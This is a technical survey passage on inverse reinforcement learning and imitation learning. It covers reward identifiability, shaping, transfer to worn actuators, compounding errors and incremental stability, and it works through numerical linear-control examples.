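The simplest reward function consistent with an expert's behavior is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000 and, for systems with finitely many states, worked out which rewards on states fit a given policy. A reward fits if the expert could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the usual policy. Since many rewards meet this condition, they chose the one that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it may not select the expert's real reward.

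Rescaling a cost is mostly harmless because it doesn't change the best policy. In the maximum-entropy model, doubling the cost halves the variance of the expert's actions, so an engineer who misjudges how noisy the expert is will infer a cost of the wrong size but still get the right best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that misjudging this noise is the only error about the expert that the (causal) maximum-entropy model is robust to, if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly.

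Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ of the state and change the stage cost to

l(x, u) + γΦ(x⁺) − Φ(x),

where x⁺ is again the next state. Over a whole path the added terms cancel in pairs, and only −Φ(x(0)) remains, provided the discounted Φ dies out along the path. No action can change the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that this is true for any dynamics.

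It stops being true for any dynamics once a program stores the cost as a function of state and action only, which is common. The old machine's next state then takes the place of x⁺. In the running example, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with no discount, choosing Φ = cx² gives the family

0.56x² + u² + c(1.2x + u)² − cx².

With c = 1 this is x² + 2.4xu + 2u², and with c = 1.4 it is 2.4(u + 0.7x)². Both have the same best policy as the original, u = −0.7x. The second is the squared difference between the action and the expert's action, with no separate penalty for distance from the goal. Apart from a constant, it is also the action's negative log-probability in the maximum-entropy model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves more generally that if the expert takes every action with some positive probability, the logarithm of that probability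 is always a valid reward. Behaviour cloning estimates that probability, so in that sense it already solves the IRL problem.

The discount factor can also trade off against the cost. In the running example, a cost qx² + u² gives the gain −0.7 whenever

q = 1.4/γ − 0.84.

An expert who doesn't discount and has a state weight of 0.56 therefore behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.5 and a state weight of 1.96, so no number of recordings of this machine can distinguish the two experts.

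### The same recordings on a weaker actuator

Suppose the motor wears out and the effect of the action falls from 1 to 0.2, so that x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.2u(k). The engineer measures the change and recomputes the policy. For a cost qx² + u² the equation for P becomes

P = q + 1.44γP/(1 + 0.04γP),

and the state multiplies by 1.2/(1 + 0.04γP) at each step. The undiscounted cost gives P = 12.7 and the discounted one gives P = 5.6. The table adds the two shaped costs, which need a slightly longer calculation.

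| Cost that fits the recordings | γ | Multiplier on the old machine | Recomputed policy | Multiplier on the worn machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56x² + u² | 1 | 0.5 | u = −2.02x | 0.80 |
| 1.96x² + u² | 0.5 | 0.5 | u = −0.60x | 1.08 |
| x² + 2.4xu + 2u² | 1 | 0.5 | u = −1.50x | 0.90 |
| 2.4(u + 0.7x)² | 1 | 0.5 | u = −0.70x | 1.06 |

From a start at 10, the first policy brings the state to about 0.1 in 20 steps, and the second takes it to about 46. The second is slightly worse than keeping the copied policy u = −0.7x, which multiplies the state by 1.06 each step. With γ = 0.5, the benefit of a hard push comes too late to count for much, so the recomputed policy pushes less when the motor weakens.

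This happens only if the actuator weakens a good deal. If its effect falls only to 0.5, the first two multipliers are 0.68 and 0.81, and both policies reach the goal. The discounted reading fails once the effect drops below about 0.29. With the effect at 0.2, the state diverges for every pair of γ and q on the curve above with γ below about 0.70.

The last row is a borderline case. When c is slightly below 1.4, the multiplier is about 0.94, because without a discount even a tiny penalty on the state rules out divergence. At exactly 1.4 the state penalty is zero, so copying the old action incurs no penalty, whatever state it leads to.

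An engineer who knows that the expert doesn't discount future costs, and that the cost has the form qx² + u², can identify the cost, because only q = 0.56 fits. Much of the practical success of inverse optimal control probably depends on assumptions like these. But the engineer supplies them, and recordings from one machine can't confirm them.

### How large the ambiguity is

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer for a noisy expert of the maximum-entropy kind. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ the weight on randomness. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces this policy and has v as its value function:

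r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)].

The policy gives no information about the value function v, as counting the unknowns also shows. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 entries, but the policy provides only 30 independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. The 10 missing numbers are the values of v, one for each state.

Skalse and Abate extend the analysis to rewards that may also depend on the next state, and to three models of the expert: perfectly optimal, maximum-entropy, and Boltzmann-rational (the expert prefers actions with higher long-run value but sometimes takes others). If the engineer uses the reward with the same dynamics and discount factor as in the recordings, the ambiguity is harmless for the two noisy models, because every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. For a perfectly optimal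 expert, a reward that fits is guaranteed only to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and it may rank the others wrongly. This could matter in practice, because a solver that stops short of the optimum returns one of those other policies.

The guarantee fails if the dynamics or the discount change even slightly. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one reward loses little as measured by the other. For any expert policy, some pairs of rewards that fit it are at distance 1 under the changed dynamics or discount.

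Shaping explains how a tiny change can do this. Suppose a cost contains the shaping term for a discount γ₁, and a program uses it with γ₂. Then

γ₁Φ(x⁺) − Φ(x) = [γ₂Φ(x⁺) − Φ(x)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(x⁺).

The bracket cancels along the path as before, but the last term remains as an extra penalty on the state the machine reaches. The recordings don't limit the size of Φ, so it can be large enough to outweigh the rest of the cost even if the discounts differ by only 0.001. A change in dynamics causes a similar problem. A term that is zero whenever the next state is 1.2x + u has no effect on the old machine, but on the worn machine every non-zero push leads to a different state, where the term could have any value.

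These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including some that no engineer would consider. They prove that fitting the expert doesn't by itself guarantee transfer, not that transfer usually fails. But the first two rows of the table use ordinary quadratic costs, so the problem doesn't depend on exotic rewards.

Skalse and Abate also prove that inference isn't robust when it starts from the wrong discount or the wrong dynamics. Engineers can often measure a machine's dynamics, but a person's discount is much harder to measure. Research on human choice suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so no single γ describes them well.

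### When a second setting settles the matter

If the same expert also drives the worn machine, the ambiguity in γ and q disappears. The undiscounted expert would push with −2.02x and the discounted expert with −0.60x, so one clean recording would be enough to tell them apart.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for two noisy experts with the same reward but different discounts or dynamics. Their policies together fix the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two settings differ enough. The condition is that no two non-constant functions w and w̃ satisfy, for every state and action,

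w(s) − γ E[w(next state)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ E[w̃(next state)],

where the right-hand side uses the second setting's discount and dynamics. If two such functions exist, each is a shaping term that the other setting can't expose. In their linear-quadratic setting, two different discounts are always enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the requirement into a test on the rank of a matrix, and proves that passing it is both necessary and sufficient.

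Policy estimates come from finite data, so the equations also need to be well-conditioned, as Cao and colleagues point out. If the two settings barely differ, a small error in either policy produces a large error in the reward. It helps if the learner can choose the settings. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner pick any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, and prove that a logarithmic number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as any method could. Because engineers can rarely change a machine's dynamics at will, Amin and Singh also study a learner who must choose from a fixed list of environments.

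The two-expert theorem assumes both discounts are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests the case where they are unknown by searching over possible discounts in steps of 0.01. In the study's main test domains, only the true discounts allowed a reward that reproduced all the experts' behaviour. But in a toy domain with just two experts, every pair of discounts allowed such a reward, and about 40 per cent of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

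A deadline can help identify the reward, just as a second setting can. Suppose the expert in the running example has a fixed number of steps and no penalty for the final state. The last push is zero because it affects only the final state. The push before it is −0.43x for the undiscounted expert and −0.59x for the one with γ = 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove that recordings of this kind determine a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant, if the discount and the final reward are known, every state is reachable and the available actions are varied enough.

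### What more recordings can settle

The consistency theorem of Wang and colleagues (2025) shows what a large amount of data can achieve on a single machine. They assume that the engineer knows the dynamics, the discount and a list of features that make up the cost. The expert must be exactly optimal, and the starting states must cover the whole state space. Their program looks for a cost l and a value function V that make the gap

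ψ(x, u) = l(x, u) + γ E[V(x⁺)] − V(x)

non-negative everywhere and as close to zero as possible on the recorded actions. This gap is the extra cost of taking action u once instead of the best action. To exclude the zero cost and other constants, they also require the integral of ψ over all states and actions to be at least 1.

The average gap on the recorded actions converges to zero. In the running example, the true cost and every cost in the shaping family give ψ = 2.4(u + 0.7x)². Any of them therefore satisfies the theorem, and Wang and colleagues leave the question of which costs are identifiable to future work.

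Measurement noise causes a separate problem. A popular shortcut puts the recorded path into the equations that an optimal path must satisfy, and chooses the weights for which the path violates them least. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, report that even slight noise can lead this method to completely different weights, and cite proofs that more data doesn't remove the error. A similar bias appears in the running example if an engineer fits the gain by least squares to noisy readings of the state. If the noise variance is a tenth of the state variance, then as the number of recordings grows, the fitted gain approaches −0.64 instead of −0.7, and the inferred q approaches 0.37 instead of 0.56.

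Bilevel search, a nested loop that solves the forward problem for every guess at the weights, copes with noise but is slow. Bečanović and colleagues instead search for the weights and a clean path together, keeping the path as close to the recording as possible while requiring it to satisfy the optimality equations exactly. In a simulated reaching task with a two-joint arm and five candidate cost terms, their method gave the same results as bilevel search under very large noise and ran 15 times faster.

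The method is reliable under fairly narrow conditions. The task had no limits on torque or joint position, and the program had to start from a solution of the forward problem. The equations it enforces are necessary for an optimal path but not sufficient. The formulation also fixes where each movement starts and ends, so the fitted path always reaches the target. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a feedback controller would reach it.

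Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, keep the fast approach but correct the data first. The square of a noisy reading, for example, exceeds the true square on average by the variance of the noise, so an engineer who knows that variance can subtract it. They also correct averages of higher powers, and prove that the corrected averages converge to within an error set by their polynomial approximation of the dynamics. The resulting estimates of the cost are consistent. They still assume that the dynamics, discount and features are known, and now also the noise distribution. But their result covers deterministic machines, and the recordings only have to include the states that the expert would visit with non-negligible probability. As before, the method recovers a cost under which the expert is optimal, which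 leaves open whether another policy or another machine converges.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the strongest result on the speed of learning. It applies to a maximum-entropy learner with a reward linear in known features, over a fixed number of steps. With n recorded paths, two quantities fall in proportion to 1/n. The first is the amount by which the divergence between the expert's and learner's distributions over paths exceeds the minimum achievable by any reward in the class. The second is the squared error in the reward weights, with errors counting more in directions that affect the fit more strongly. Earlier guarantees fell as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many paths would shrink those bounds tenfold and the new one a hundredfold.

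The result holds even if the expert doesn't fit the model and the recordings don't cover every state. But changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour doesn't change the error, so the weights remain ambiguous. The learned policy is also defined only up to the last step, so a bound on it can't establish asymptotic stability.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a method that converges on a single reward because the engineer removes the ambiguity beforehand. The method estimates the expert's action probabilities by ordinary classification, then finds a value function by regression, and combines the two into a reward. It assumes a noisy, maximum-entropy expert and a known discount, and it learns about the dynamics from recorded transitions. The engineer must also supply a normalisation, such as the reward for doing nothing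 in each state. The bound on the error in the reward depends on the errors in the two estimates.

The normalisation can determine where the machine goes. In the running example, setting the cost of doing nothing to 0.56x² recovers the true cost. Setting it to x² gives the third row of the table, and setting it to 1.176x² gives the fourth, which fails on the worn machine. More data makes the estimate more precise but can't be used to detect a wrong normalisation.

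### When the right policy is enough

Skalse and Abate accept that someone who only wants to imitate an expert doesn't need the expert's true preferences. For example, all four costs in the table give the same policy on the original machine, u = −0.7x, which halves the state at every step. A theorem for the 2025 classification method similarly shows that, under fixed dynamics and a fixed discount, every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies.

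This is a good reply if the machine is the same as in the recordings, with the same discount and starting states, because the machine then follows an exact copy of the expert's policy. If the copy is not exact, small errors can grow along a path. But accepting the reply means giving up the main advantage of inferring a cost, which was to plan for a machine that has changed. The table shows what can happen when the machine changes.

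The reply can also fail when the machine is unchanged but starts somewhere new. Suppose all the recordings of the running example begin within 1 of the goal, and the learned cost is 0.56x² + u² up to a distance of 10 and only u² beyond it. This cost explains every recording perfectly, because returning to the goal from x = 1 costs 1.4 and getting past 10 costs at least 28, so the best policy near the goal is still u = −0.7x. From x = 9, returning to the goal costs 113. Doing nothing costs 45 on the first step, takes the state to 10.8, and costs nothing after that. The best policy for the learned cost therefore lets the state grow without limit.

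The 2025 theorem of Wang and colleagues excludes this case by requiring starts throughout the state space, which may be impractical or dangerous on a real machine. Their 2026 version drops that requirement, so it no longer protects against this case in states the expert never visits.

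## Proofs about how small errors grow along a path

A learned policy nearly always differs a little from the expert's. Each small difference takes the machine slightly off the expert's path, to states where the recordings give less guidance, so its next action may be further off. Researchers call this growth compounding error. Supervised learning usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that imitation learning breaks this assumption, because the policy's own actions affect which states it reaches later.

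### A small error at every step

Take the running example again, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). Suppose the learner's action is off by δ on the expert's path, and changes by K for each unit of displacement from that path. Let e(k) be the gap between the learner's state and the expert's. At each step the drift multiplies the gap by 1.2, the learner's response adds K times the gap, and the error adds δ:

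e(k+1) = (1.2 + K)·e(k) + δ = c·e(k) + δ.

If the gap starts at zero, then after k steps it is e(k) = δ(1 + c + c² + … + c^(k−1)). If K = −0.7, as it is for the expert, then c = 0.5 and the gap always stays below 2δ. If K = −0.1, then c = 1.1 and the gap after 50 steps is about 1,164δ. A program that replays the recorded actions at their original time steps has K = 0, and its gap after 50 steps is about 45,000δ.

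A test on the expert's states measures δ but can almost completely miss a bad K. For example, the policy u = −0.1x makes the state grow by 10 per cent a step. On a recording of 10,000 steps that starts at 10, the policy's root-mean-square error is only 0.07, although the expert's first action was −7. The error is small because the expert gets close to the goal within a few steps. After that the machine is almost still, and any gain gives nearly the right action.

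For a policy u = Kx, the state shrinks when 1.2 + K is between −1 and 1, so K must be between −2.2 and −0.2. The expert's gain of −0.7 is 0.5 below the upper limit. Suppose an engineer has one recording that starts at 1, with each action measured with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. The gain fitted by least squares then has a standard error of 0.43, and about one fit in eight falls outside the range and makes the machine diverge. With ten such recordings, fewer than one fit in 5,000 falls outside the range.

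Inferring a cost can prevent this failure. If the engineer knows the factor 1.2 and fits a cost qx² + u² with positive q and no discount, the resulting gain always lies between −1.2 and −0.37, however noisy the recordings are. But with a discount factor below about 0.83, a small enough q gives a gain that lets errors grow.

### Counting mistakes over a fixed horizon

The classical bounds are based on the number of wrong actions rather than on distances. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε on the expert's states. The first mistake happens at any particular step with probability at most ε, and it can increase the loss on every remaining step by up to 1. Summing over the task gives a bound of about εH²/2 on the expected extra loss, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

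*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states Ross and Bagnell's bound as min{H, εH²}, up to a constant, and attributes the H² factor to the learner being unable to recover after a mistake. It also constructs problems where errors must compound even when the expert's policy is deterministic, so the H² factor isn't just a flaw of behaviour cloning.

Matching whole paths, as most IRL methods do, improves the bound. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats imitation as a game in which an opponent looks for a reward that separates the learner from the expert. If the opponent compares rewards along the learner's own runs, and the learner keeps the average difference per step below ε, the total loss over T steps grows at most like εT. If the comparison uses only the expert's states, the loss can grow like εT². The paper also proves lower bounds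 of the same order for both cases.

But ε measures a different thing in each of these bounds. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff for 100 steps, and its policy can step off only at the first step, with probability 0.01. On the expert's path, the chance of a wrong action averages 0.0001 a step. On the robot's own runs, the opponent can penalise every step spent at the bottom, so the average difference is about 0.01 a step. If each step at the bottom adds a loss of 1, the expected total loss is about 1, which equals both 0.0001 × 100² and 0.01 × 100. Matching whole paths exposes the fall during training, but it also makes a small ε harder to reach, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge.

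Another way to expose the problem is to ask the expert what to do in states that the learner has reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduces DAgger, an algorithm that does this, and proves that its mistakes grow only linearly with the length of the task. Swamy and colleagues give a bound that also depends on how many steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. Asking the expert doesn't help much after a mistake that nobody can recover from.

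Later work suggests that the gap between cloning and these methods is often smaller than the worst case. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result that the apparent advantage of asking the expert disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that the learner's inability to represent the expert is a more fundamental cause of compounding errors in cloning than too little data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that when the dynamics are deterministic and each method has a suitable model, the errors of IRL and cloning fall at the same rate as recordings accumulate. In their analysis, IRL is preferable when the expert's reward is simple but the expert's policy is hard to write down directly.

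Counting wrong actions is of little use for a robot arm, because a motor torque can take any value and a learner almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which n samples determine a function to within 1/n, but the learned value still differs from the true one with probability 1. With that probability of error, the classical bound allows the maximum loss on every step.

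### Incremental stability

For continuous actions, the useful question is whether the effect of a disturbance fades. A system is incrementally stable if any two of its paths draw together once their actions agree. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of this property, with constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ Cρᵗ |x(1) − x′(1)| + C Σ ρ^(t−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|,

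where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. Under the expert's policy, the running example satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, if u and u′ stand for disturbances added to the expert's action.

Asymptotic stability is a weaker property because it concerns only where each path ends. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example. At each step, a state in the plane moves closer to the goal and rotates around it, anticlockwise if the state is to the right of the goal and clockwise if it is to the left. Suppose it rotates by 10 degrees and moves 1 per cent closer each time. Two states that start at distance 1 below the goal, very close together on either side of the vertical line through it, are about 1.8 apart after nine steps. Both still reach the goal, but a tiny error has sent them round opposite sides of it, where one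 of them might hit an obstacle.

If the learner's closed loop is incrementally stable, small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the policy's extra cost is then at most (2 + L)C/(1 − ρ) times its total error on the expert's states, where L limits how steeply the action changes with the state. This assumes that the cost changes no faster than the state and action do. In the running example, the factor is 5.4 for a learner with the expert's response, however long the task. The goal is a resting point under that policy, so every path also converges to it. It is hard to ensure that the learner's closed loop is incrementally stable when only the expert's is known to be.

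### Exponential growth with a stable expert and a stable machine

Simchowitz and colleagues study imitation problems that look easy. The dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and deterministic, and the system is incrementally stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The learner gets n recordings of H steps each. It doesn't know the dynamics, and after the recordings it can neither run the system nor consult the expert.

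Their main theorem concerns learners that return a "simple" policy. Such a policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. They construct a family of problems in which some algorithm achieves an error of about ε on the expert's states, where ε is a power of 1/n. But for any algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

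min{1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)},

where L and M limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy can be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε falls in proportion to 1/n, then keeping the first term steady takes twice as many recordings for every 14 steps added to the task.

Two linear machines are at the centre of the proof. With one choice of its free parameter, they are:

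| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Without control input, both machines settle to zero. When each is controlled by its own expert, one step takes x to zero and y to 0.6 of its value on both machines. If every recording starts with x = 0, then x stays at zero and the expert's action on both machines is u = −0.3y and v = 0. A learner therefore cannot tell from the recordings which machine produced them or how the expert would respond to a non-zero x.

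A linear learner that matches these recordings must use u = ax − 0.3y for some a. On machine A, each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a, so for x to shrink, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2, the same band as in the running example. On machine B, the multiplier is −0.95 + a, so a must lie between −0.05 and 1.95, which doesn't overlap with the band for machine A. The best compromise, a = −0.125, multiplies the size of x by 1.075 at each step on both machines, so an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1.4 in 100 steps.

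Machine A is stable on its own but becomes unstable under an almost perfect copy of a good expert. A displacement in x changes y, and y then pulls x back. The expert's −0.3y term cancels that pull, and its −1.2x term brings x to zero instead. The learner has seen only the −0.3y term, so it cancels the pull without replacing it. Doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't imitate the expert. The term 1/(ML²) in the theorem covers learners that deviate from the expert in order to stay stable.

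The full proof also needs a source of initial error in x. Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of starting states where the expert's action is a nonlinear function that can be learned from n recordings only to within about ε. From there the expert reaches the goal in one step, while the learner misses it by about ε in the x direction. When they trained a cloned policy on this construction, its performance in operation worsened while its error on held-out expert data fell.

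The result is stronger for machines that are unstable on their own, even if the expert stabilises them. The lower bound is then a constant times min{2^H · ε, 1}, and it applies to every algorithm that learns only from the recordings, even if its policy is random, abrupt or dependent on the past. For a task of 20 steps, 2^H is about a million. The theorem requires a machine with many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps. The running example is also unstable on its own, but it has only one state variable, and its recordings show how the expert responds to displacement.

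### Policies and recordings that escape

Simchowitz and colleagues use a system with one state variable, x, to show why each restriction on simple policies matters. The next state is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Near the goal, a smooth policy behaves like u = Kx, and no K stabilises both versions. But a policy that alternates between u = 1.2x and u = −1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels the first term. At worst, the state first grows by a factor of 2.4.

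Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time. After ten steps, the state has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being nonzero, in which case it has grown about 6,300-fold. A deterministic policy can get the same effect by alternating between the actions in increasingly narrow rings around the goal, but its actions then change abruptly from one ring to the next. A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the first move and use it afterward. For a broader class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, in which the error grows exponentially only up to a certain level. That level falls more slowly with n than the error on the expert's states does.

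Robot-learning systems already use a related trick called action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine is incrementally stable on its own. The policy doesn't react to errors during a chunk, so the machine's own stability has time to shrink them. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller already tracks the commanded position. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) traces the benefit to predicting the expert's actions from past states, and proves that a policy that simply acts on delayed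 information gets the same reduction in compounding errors.

Machines that are unstable on their own require different recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, the error of ordinary cloning with a smooth policy grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues get a similar guarantee by adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations. In the two-machine example, the noise would push x away from zero, and the recordings would then show whether the expert responds with −1.2x or 0.95x.

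### Which IRL methods the theorems cover

The lower bounds depend on what information the learner has and what kind of policy it returns. If the learner has only the recordings, inferring a cost function before computing the policy does not change the bounds.

| Method | Information beyond the recordings | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | Yes |
| IRL from recordings alone, including with dynamics fitted to those recordings | None | Yes |
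| Inverse optimal control with known dynamics | The laws of motion | No |
| Adversarial or maximum-entropy IRL with practice runs | The learner's own runs, on the machine or in an accurate simulator | No |

The "yes" for machines that are stable on their own applies only to simple policies. The row on fitted dynamics follows from machines A and B, because a model fitted to recordings with x = 0 could equally well be either one.

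Simchowitz and colleagues write that their bounds cover IRL without further interaction, citing generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method. But the bounds don't apply to GAIL as people normally run it, because GAIL compares rewards along the learner's own runs, as Swamy and colleagues note. Viano and colleagues define IRL as learning with access to the environment or its dynamics, and under that definition the bounds cover no IRL method.

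Methods that the theorems don't cover may avoid the problem, but they aren't guaranteed to. An engineer who knows the dynamics can restrict the search to policies that stabilise the machine. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this is enough to prevent compounding, though it may be slow to compute. Standard IRL doesn't restrict the search in this way. Practice runs help only if they include the relevant displacements and last long enough for the growth to be visible. A simulator can also be wrong. For example, a = 0.95 would pass a test in a simulator built for machine B, but on machine A it multiplies x by 2.15 at every step.

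Viano and colleagues prove that an important class of methods that learn a value function from recordings alone, including some popular algorithms, can fail to match the expert even with unlimited data. These methods try to match the expert's total reward but not the states it visits, so the learner may end up in states that the recordings don't cover.

### What smooth value functions can establish

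Pfrommer and colleagues prove an equivalence between a condition on value functions and incremental stability of the learner's closed loop, but it requires many rewards, whereas IRL produces one reward and its value function. They use the rewards to tell states apart, so for any two states, some reward in the set must differ by an amount comparable to a power of the distance between them.

The theorem uses a version of incremental stability in which only one of the two paths is disturbed. A policy has this property, with a given rate of decay, exactly when all its value functions are smooth in the following sense. A small change in the starting state or the first action changes the value by only a limited amount. This must hold for every reward in the set and every weighting of future steps with a finite total, and the limit must tighten as the weight moves to later steps.

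A one-dimensional example shows why the theorem requires so many weightings. Suppose the closed loop multiplies the state x by m at each step, the reward is x itself, and the discount factor is γ. The values of two starting points one unit apart then differ by 1/(1 − γm), as long as γm is below 1. If m = 0.5, this difference is at most 2 for every γ. If m = 1.05 and γ = 0.9, the difference is about 18, even though the paths keep moving apart, and it becomes infinite only when γ reaches about 0.95. With a single discount factor and rewards that change in proportion to distance, smooth value functions therefore allow a displacement to grow by a factor of up to 1/γ per step, which at γ = 0.99 is about 23,000-fold growth over 1,000 steps.

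With a single weighting, an adversary must also be able to change the reward from step to step. Suppose the policy sends x to −x at every step, so the state never settles. With the fixed reward x, the rewards over any even number of steps sum to zero from every starting state, so the value function looks smooth. If the adversary flips the sign of the reward at each step, the rewards add up instead of cancelling.

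Adversarial IRL also searches for a reward that distinguishes the learner from the expert, but it compares their average total rewards over the initial states in the data. It doesn't check how quickly the learner's total reward changes between nearby initial states, let alone for every way of weighting rewards over time. Matching the expert's average is therefore not enough to meet the conditions of the equivalence.

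### What a fixed horizon leaves open

When Pfrommer and colleagues apply their result to a horizon of H steps, the smoothness of the value functions limits displacements only up to step H. The path bounds have the same limitation. Swamy and colleagues' εT grows without bound as T increases. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem assumes a bound on the sum of the features over the remaining steps. That bound usually grows with the length of the task, and the theorem requires more recordings as it grows.

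A policy can satisfy such a bound and still diverge. If each step multiplies a displacement by 1.05, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 0.01 after 50 steps, which is small enough to pass most tests, but to 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200. An engineer may be able to collect enough recordings to keep the error small up to any horizon chosen in advance, but convergence requires one policy, learned from a fixed set of recordings, to bring the error to zero as time goes on.

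The lower bounds also cover only a finite horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues cap the cost of each step at 1, and the exponential growth in their bounds stops at a fixed level, so the theorems prove only that the learner strays far from the expert within H steps. After that, the learner could diverge, circle forever, settle at a spurious attractor, or return to the goal.

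## Proofs and benchmark runs on whether training settles

The bounds on growing errors assume a finished policy. If training never settles, the resulting policy depends on when the program stops, so a large part of IRL theory is about whether training settles.

### Matching totals in apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, stops once the learner's discounted feature totals are close enough to the expert's. One version keeps a mixture of all the policies found so far. In each round, it sets the reward weights to the expert's totals minus the mixture's totals, finds the best policy for that reward, and adds this policy to the mixture in the proportion that brings the mixture's totals closest to the expert's.

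A short geometric argument shows that this must stop. The new policy is the best one for the chosen weights, so it scores at least as well as the expert. Seen from the mixture, its totals therefore lie level with the expert's or beyond them. Let t be the distance between the mixture's totals and the expert's before the round, t′ the distance after it, and M the largest possible distance between two sets of totals, which is √k/(1 − γ) for k features that each lie between 0 and 1. Then

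1/t′² ≥ 1/t² + 1/M².

After n rounds, the distance is at most M/√n, so the program gets within ε of the expert after at most k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds. With k = 10 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 100,000 rounds, and each round requires solving a complete forward problem.

Late failures barely affect these totals. At γ = 0.99, a total can reach 100, but if the machine copies the expert for 1,000 steps and then leaves the goal for good, the total changes by at most about 0.004. The guarantee also covers only the average over the mixture, from which the machine draws one policy at the start of each run. A policy drawn in 1 per cent of runs shifts each total by at most 1, however badly it performs.

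### When the policy lags behind the cost

Zeng and colleagues point out that their shortcut of improving the policy by only one step before each update of the cost function can make training unstable. The update rule assumes that the policy is optimal for the current cost function, and a partly improved policy may be far from optimal.

In the running example, the right weight on x² is q = 0.56, and the expert's sum of x² is 133.3. Suppose the current guess is q = 1, but the policy is still the one for q = 0.3. The learner's sum is then 153.6. Because this is higher than the expert's, the program raises q, even though q is already too high.

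A simplified model shows what happens over many rounds. Let z be the weight for which the current policy would be best. In each round, the policy closes a tenth of the gap between z and q, and then the program corrects q:

z ← z + 0.1(q − z)
q ← q − b(z − 0.56)

With b = 0.2 and a start at q = z = 1, the guess q falls below 0.56 in the sixth round. It keeps falling to 0.27 before it turns back, because the policy still behaves as if q were larger. Later swings get smaller. If the program solved the forward problem fully each time, q would approach 0.56 without swinging. The swings also disappear if b is below about 0.026, so the policy has to adapt about four times as fast as the cost to avoid them.

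Zeng and colleagues base their proof on the same idea. They show that the error in the policy's action values obeys

error now ≤ γ × previous error + 2L × latest change in the reward weights,

where L is a constant that depends on the problem. If the weights never change by more than s in a round, the error eventually settles below about 2Ls/(1 − γ). Over K rounds with steps proportional to 1/√K, both the policy's average lag and the average squared gradient of the likelihood fall in proportion to 1/√K. When the reward is linear in the features, any stationary point of the likelihood is also its maximum, so training finds the best fit.

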